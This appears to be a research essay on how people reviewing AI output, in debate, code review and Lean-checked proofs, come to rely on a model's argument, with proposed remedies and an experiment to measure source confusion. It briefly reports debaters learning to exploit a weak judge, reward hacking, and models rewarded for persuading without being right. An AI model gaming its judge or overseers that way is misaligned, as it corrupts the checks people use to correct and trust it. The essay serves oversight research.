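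A judge can choose between two arguments without testing either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models. The judges saw only the debaters' accounts of the story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. Only 30% of judges could say afterwards which side had used one.

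Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that presentation sways people even when an opponent can respond. They rewrote only the speeches of the side using a rhetorical trick, so the opponent never had the chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. A capable opponent might reduce the effect by doing so. The researchers also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six models.

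People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may mean that focusing on evidence helps, or only that physical evidence was more useful in the easier stories.

Debate could create its own form of source confusion. If Bob points out a flaw in Alice's argument, the judge may come to believe that they spotted it themselves. They would then think they had tested Alice's argument, when they had only accepted Bob's. This does no harm if Bob is right, but if his objection is false, the judge will feel that they have found a mistake of Alice's and may be less willing to listen to her answer.

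### Whether a training signal needs independence

Developers mainly want debate for training, which requires accurate verdicts but doesn't require judges to reach them independently. A judge who copies the conclusion of a reliable debater gives the same reward as one who works everything out, and the judge's belief about where the verdict came from doesn't affect that reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate in this role, as a way to label answers with rewards rather than a way to help people find the truth.

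This reply is correct about any single verdict, and it removes much of the worry about false reports. It is weaker over the course of training, because training changes the arguments. Suppose a judge approves whatever persuades them, and 90% of the persuasive answers are currently right. The model is rewarded for persuading, so it may learn to persuade without being right, and that percentage would then fall. An independent check would still catch the wrong answers it caught before.

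According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found that judges in consultancy agreed more often with stronger consultants. Because the consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate. In debate, by contrast, verdicts improved when the debaters were made more persuasive. A judge who depends on a model's argument is therefore a greater danger when only one model is arguing.

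The safety case also relies on models to imitate human judges, and the two can react differently to the same debates. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also describe recent experiments that used debate for training. In one, debate with a weaker model as judge made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate led to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted.

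A developer can watch for signs that judges are being exploited by retesting them during training on questions with known answers. On questions that nobody can answer without the models, the developer can't tell from rising approval rates whether the answers are improving or the arguments are just becoming more persuasive.

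## Keeping the reviewer's check separate, and testing whether it was

Managers can organise review so that verdicts depend less on the model's argument, or so that a record shows which verdicts depended on it. Some of the remedies below lead reviewers to make more independent checks, while others only help them remember correctly which checks they made.

### Judging before reading the argument

A reviewer who writes down a judgment before reading the model's argument can't have taken the judgment from that argument. For the login change, the reviewer would read the code, write down what could go wrong and how to test for it, and only then read the model's ten steps. A reviewer who hasn't yet seen the model's claim that only one function uses the table has more reason to ask what else uses it.

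Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them. The table shows their choices when the AI was wrong.

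| Design | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped, but people using them still did much worse than people without an AI. Results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first prevents more errors than a 30-second wait. But answering first leaves a record, so if somebody chooses the right ingredient and then switches to the AI's wrong one, a colleague can still use the first answer.

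With the forcing designs, people chose the right ingredient about as often over all the questions as when they saw the suggestion immediately (57% and 56%), which implies that they did slightly worse when the AI was right.

Professionals can benefit too. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in animal X-rays. Eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing which findings an AI had flagged, and 11 saw the flags from the start. The first group reported 65% of the flagged findings and the second 71%, a difference that barely met the study's lenient significance threshold. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image. But the first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional judgments after seeing the flags, although the AI was more accurate than either group.

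When the model is better than the reviewer, holding back its answer can make the final decision worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who used an AI from the start scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. A hospital might reasonably let doctors use the AI from the start. A supervisor who wants evidence about whether the model is right still needs the reviewer's judgment from before they saw the model's answer, even if collecting it doesn't improve the final decision.

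Everett and colleagues also noticed that the doctor's answer could influence the AI. They had told the AI to analyse each case before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggested that it did not. Reviewers should therefore save their first judgment where the model can't read it, or the model's agreement will add little.

Some reviewers, like the people who judged answers to the engineering entrance exam, can't form a judgment of their own. They could look at the evidence before the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a system that shows food scientists the evidence first, and observed six people using it. Some found problems by tracing an answer back to the facts behind it, but no one could verify information that was missing from both the system's evidence and their own knowledge. An older function that serves the phone app could be missing from a reviewer's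 evidence and knowledge in the same way.

### Asking where each idea came from

A review form could ask who tested each step. The best support for this comes from the 1997 experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks, in which people presented fewer old ideas as new when told to track where each one came from. According to Elliman, people made fewer mistakes when their main task was to name the source than when they were busy solving a problem. Elliman also reports fewer mistakes when people took the test alone with the experimenter, where they could feel less anonymous. Evidently, people often have some information about an idea's source but don't consult it.

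This remedy takes a few minutes, and a colleague who asks in person may get more careful answers than an anonymous form. It mainly addresses faulty memory, but a reviewer who has to write "nobody tested step 6" may also go and run the search. It works best before approval, because warning people just before a memory test two weeks later did not stop them from claiming they had performed actions they had only watched. Paying people to avoid the error hardly helped either.

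### Logs of who did what

If software records every command the agent and the reviewer run, an auditor can tell whether there was a search without relying on anyone's memory. The record should be automatic, because reviewers who fill in a log afterwards can write down checks they only imagined. The log helps with false reports, but it doesn't change the original decision unless the reviewer reads it before approving.

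Reading the model's account of its work can help. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people checked an agent's work using a step-by-step record of what it had done. They judged the work correctly in 11 of the 13 sessions in which they compared the output with the record, but in only 4 of the 8 in which they looked at the two separately. They chose how to work, so those who made the comparison may already have been more careful.

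A log of commands doesn't show why somebody ran them or what they concluded. Lumbroso recommends that each report of completed work also list what the agent did not verify. For the login change, the reviewer would have known exactly what to do if the report had included "I did not search for other functions that read the table." Lumbroso acknowledges that somebody still has to check such a statement, since an agent can leave out the gap that matters. To test the record itself, Lumbroso suggests having a second reader use it to predict what the agent would do if circumstances changed.

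### Planting known errors

A manager can put false steps into some arguments and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into images of real bags. The manager knows that the planted steps are false, but in medicine it can be harder to know what someone reading a scan should have found. The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* were scored against the majority opinion of other radiologists, who often disagreed with one another.

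Planted errors would expose the reviewer in the earlier calculation, who follows 60% of the arguments but sincerely reports checking them all. Out of 25 planted errors, this reviewer would catch about 8, while someone who checked everything would catch about 20. The estimate would be rough, since 8 out of 25 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 17% to 52%.

Measuring a detection rate requires a fixed set of planted errors. In an early study with five students, Lee and colleagues planted errors by, for example, reversing whether a chemical was associated with more or less of a disease. Their system wrote its answers live, so the number of visible errors varied and unplanned mistakes could appear beside the planted ones. The study was still good enough for observing how people check. Planted errors must also resemble those the model makes. Unlike a screener, who knows what a gun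 looks like, a reviewer of the login change has to notice that a function is missing from the argument.

This method measures weak checking from any cause. A reviewer who misses a planted error may have knowingly deferred to the model, searched badly, or mistaken the model's argument for their own check. Planted errors also take time to review, and somebody must remove them before the code is used.

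### Giving a second reviewer only the claim

A second reviewer who never sees the argument can't be persuaded by it. The manager would ask the second reviewer, "Which functions read the logins table?" and withhold both the agent's answer and the first reviewer's verdict. Asking them to "confirm that only one function reads the table" would reveal the agent's answer.

In the earlier example, adding a second reviewer who followed the same arguments barely raised the share of approved answers that were right, to 81.8%. If the second reviewer instead checked every answer independently, with the same pass rates as before, they would pass 648 of the 720 right answers that the first reviewer approved and 34 of the 170 wrong ones, so 95.0% of the answers both approved would be right. Checking without the argument may be harder, but even if the second reviewer passed only 80% of right answers and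 as many as 30% of wrong ones, the share would be 91.9%.

Agreement between reviewers is less reassuring when they have all seen the same AI output. In *Who Goes First?*, seeing the AI's flags from the start made radiologists agree with each other more than making their own diagnosis first (0.55 versus 0.49, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Radiologists who saw the flags from the start also tended to agree with them even when the AI was wrong.

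This remedy reduces dependence on the argument, but it requires a full second check and doesn't correct the first reviewer's memory. Somebody also has to choose which claims the second reviewer gets. If they take the claims from the agent's ten steps, the second reviewer won't consider any danger the agent left out.

### Explaining the argument in one's own words

Managers may ask reviewers to explain an argument in their own words. Research on explanatory depth supports this, because people often rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. A reviewer who tries to explain why the program refuses expired logins will reach the claim that nothing else reads the table, and may notice that they can't say how anyone knows this.

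The same exercise could also distort the reviewer's memory. People who improve someone else's idea are more likely to recall it as their own, and participants in the AI Memory Gap experiment said that most of the AI ideas they had put into their own sentences were theirs.

The benefit of having reviewers explain an argument is difficult to get without the harm, because both seem to come from the same mental work. The reviewer has to produce sentences and connections that the model had supplied before. This exposes gaps, because the reviewer can no longer rely on the text. It also leaves memories of having produced something, which the reviewer may later mistake for memories of having worked out the claim. A more demanding explanation could therefore expose more gaps and create more false memories.

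Even working out what an idea implies may be enough to make people forget where it came from. In the traffic-accident study, people repeated more ideas when they believed that town planners, rather than students, had proposed them. Elliman adds that when people had to think of an implication for each idea, they repeated the supposed students' ideas as often as the planners'. But elaborating on ideas has sometimes helped people notice that the ideas were old, so it remains unclear when elaboration causes the error and when it prevents it.

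A reviewer notices a gap while they can still run a search, but the false memories in these studies appeared mainly about a week later. A log can correct a false memory of having searched, but it can't help a reviewer who approved the change because they never noticed the gap. This is a good reason to keep the explanation and also protect the record of where each claim came from.

The harm might begin sooner, however, because a reviewer who explains the argument fluently may feel that they have shown it to be true. The lenders who worked alone online hardly lowered their ratings when they wrote out how the model worked, so writing an explanation doesn't reliably make people doubt. The reviewer should therefore also have to say what evidence supports each step.

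How reviewers explain an argument could matter too. They can explain it without improving it, and can write "the agent says that only one function reads the table" instead of stating this as a fact. No known experiment tests whether such wording protects the writer's memory, but later readers of the note can see whose claim it was.

### A proposed order of steps

The following order is a proposal. The evidence above supports parts of it, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

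1. Read the change without the model's argument. Write down what could make it unsafe and a test for each danger, and save the list where the model can't read it.
2. Run those tests while software records them.
3. Read the argument. Mark each step as "I tested this", "the log shows that the agent tested this" or "nobody has shown me a test".
4. Put the argument away and explain from memory why the change is safe, naming the source of each claim.
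5. Test the steps that you could not explain, and any untested step that the conclusion depends on.
6. Update the marks, give the verdict and save both together.
7. Only then reword or improve the argument for other readers.

The marks come before the explanation so that the reviewer records the sources while they are still easy to tell apart. Improving the argument comes last, when it can no longer affect the verdict or the marks. For the login change, step 1 might lead the reviewer to search for other functions immediately. If it didn't, step 6 of the agent's argument would still have the third mark, and the reviewer would have to test that step before approving the change.

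Following all seven steps for every change would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Managers could require them for changes where a mistake would be serious and for a random sample of the rest.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, software can do much of the checking. *Lean* is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and their proofs. A program called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Running the kernel is an independent check, since a proof with a wrong step will fail however persuasive the accompanying paper is.

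In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly stating that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even if a poor approximation is good enough. The day after the release, Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reported that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that almost none of OpenAI's new proofs had apparently been understood by anyone yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked one of OpenAI's models for two of the paper's central claims, which the model pieced together from passages throughout the text.

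A reader in that position depends on a model to explain a model's argument, and could easily overestimate how much they have checked. Because Lean checks the proof, its correctness doesn't rest on the reader's sense of having checked it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), that believing a result because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. But someone who believes it for that reason can say that they are relying on Lean, and anyone with the code and a powerful enough computer can rerun the check.

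Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version is false because it uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the statement as well-formed, but nobody will be able to prove it.

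A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one that resembled Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version used a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the number. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the statement for 20 and every other even number from 6 up. The proof passed all six kernel checks.

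OpenAI's release shows why readers need to compare the two statements. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only one of the corollaries. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the computer had checked the main result.

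Experts can test a formal statement much as a reviewer tests a claim. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) describe how their committee examined a proof in mathematical physics. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. These were independent checks because the submission could have failed. A reader who instead asks a model what the formal statement means, and finds the answer reasonable, depends on the model for the one part of the check that Lean leaves to people.

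Checking a statement can itself be a large job. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the hardest definitions.

Readers can also be wrong about which proof the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI can change an argument while translating it into Lean, and report that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the written one. The Lean proof of a theorem can be correct even if the paper's argument is flawed, so a reader who learns the argument from the paper and thinks Lean verified it would be wrong about where their confidence comes from.

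Most of what reviewers approve has no formal statement. A program could prove that only one function reads the logins table, but somebody would still have to decide whether that makes the change safe.

### An experiment that would measure the error

Suppose an experimenter asks working programmers to review six code changes each, and an agent defends each change in eight steps. Software records every command they run and every file they open. The experimenter randomly assigns the 48 steps to three equal groups:

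- **Tested by the reviewer.** The reviewer has to run a test of the step before continuing.
- **Described as tested.** The agent writes that it ran a test and reports the result, but there was no test.
- **Untested.** The agent only asserts the step.

Four of the 16 steps in each group are false, and a short test would reveal each error. Reviewers may also test other steps, but the experimenter should analyse those separately, because people might choose the steps they remember or understand best.

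After giving their verdicts, half the reviewers say who checked each step. All of them answer the same question a week later, with 16 new steps mixed in. Only half answer at once because the first round of questions might help people remember. The possible answers are:

- I ran a test that could have shown the step was false.
- The agent said that it had tested the step, and I did not test it.
- I read the step and agreed with it, but I know of no test.
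- This step was not in the argument.

These options separate people who think they ran a test from those who count careful reading as a check. Reviewers would earn money for naming the source correctly and lose nothing for skipping a test, so they would have little reason to lie.

The experiment also has to show that verdicts depended on the argument. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that agreement with an AI isn't enough, because people may have reached the same view without it. A comparison group would judge the same claims without seeing the agent's argument. If 70% of reviewers with the argument accepted a false claim and 40% of the comparison group did, the argument would account for the 30-point difference. Recording reviewers' answers before they see the argument would show which of them switched, but it might also prevent the error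 being studied, so it belongs in a separate group.

#### Separating memory from guessing

Reviewers who forget who checked a step will sometimes guess that they checked it themselves. Suppose they remember who checked 60% of the steps they didn't test, and guess "I ran a test" for a quarter of the rest. They will then falsely claim to have tested 10% of all the steps they didn't test, even if the agent's argument didn't mislead them.

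The experimenter can use the untested steps and the new steps to estimate how often people guess this way. If the guessing rate is 25%, reviewers who remembered nothing about the steps described as tested would falsely claim 25% of them. A false-claim rate of 40% would mean that the agent's description had made people think they ran the test. A rate of 20% would be harder to interpret, because reviewers might just have forgotten more of these steps. The experimenter would then need a statistical model like the one in the AI Memory Gap experiment.

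| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the verdict, reviewers claim to have tested many steps that the agent only described as tested, and few untested ones | Source confusion while deciding, especially if they also accepted the false steps because of the argument |
| The same difference appears only a week later | Source confusion in memory, which did not affect the decision |
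| Reviewers accept false steps but correctly answer that they did not test them | Knowing deference, which counts against source confusion |
| Reviewers claim steps of every kind, including new ones, at about the same rate | Guessing, or a belief that they usually check |
| Reviewers test a false step and still accept it | A weak check of their own |

Reviewers might also credit the agent with tests that they ran themselves. If this happened as often as the opposite error, they would be confusing the two sources without favouring themselves, as participants did with the artificial partner SAM. Their reports would still be unreliable.

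About 75 reviewers in the main group would be enough to detect a fairly small effect, such as reviewers falsely claiming 10% of the untested steps and 15% of those described as tested. If the true difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 75 reviewers would give about an 80% chance of a statistically clear result. The group that answers immediately and the group that answers a week later would each need to be that large.

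The same experiment could examine the two conflicting effects of explanation. Reviewers would explain half of the arguments in their own words before giving a verdict. If both effects are real, they should catch more false steps in those arguments than in the others and, a week later, claim to have run more tests that never took place. Another group could follow the proposed order. The proposal would succeed if this group caught at least as many false steps as the reviewers who only explained the arguments, and made fewer false claims of testing.
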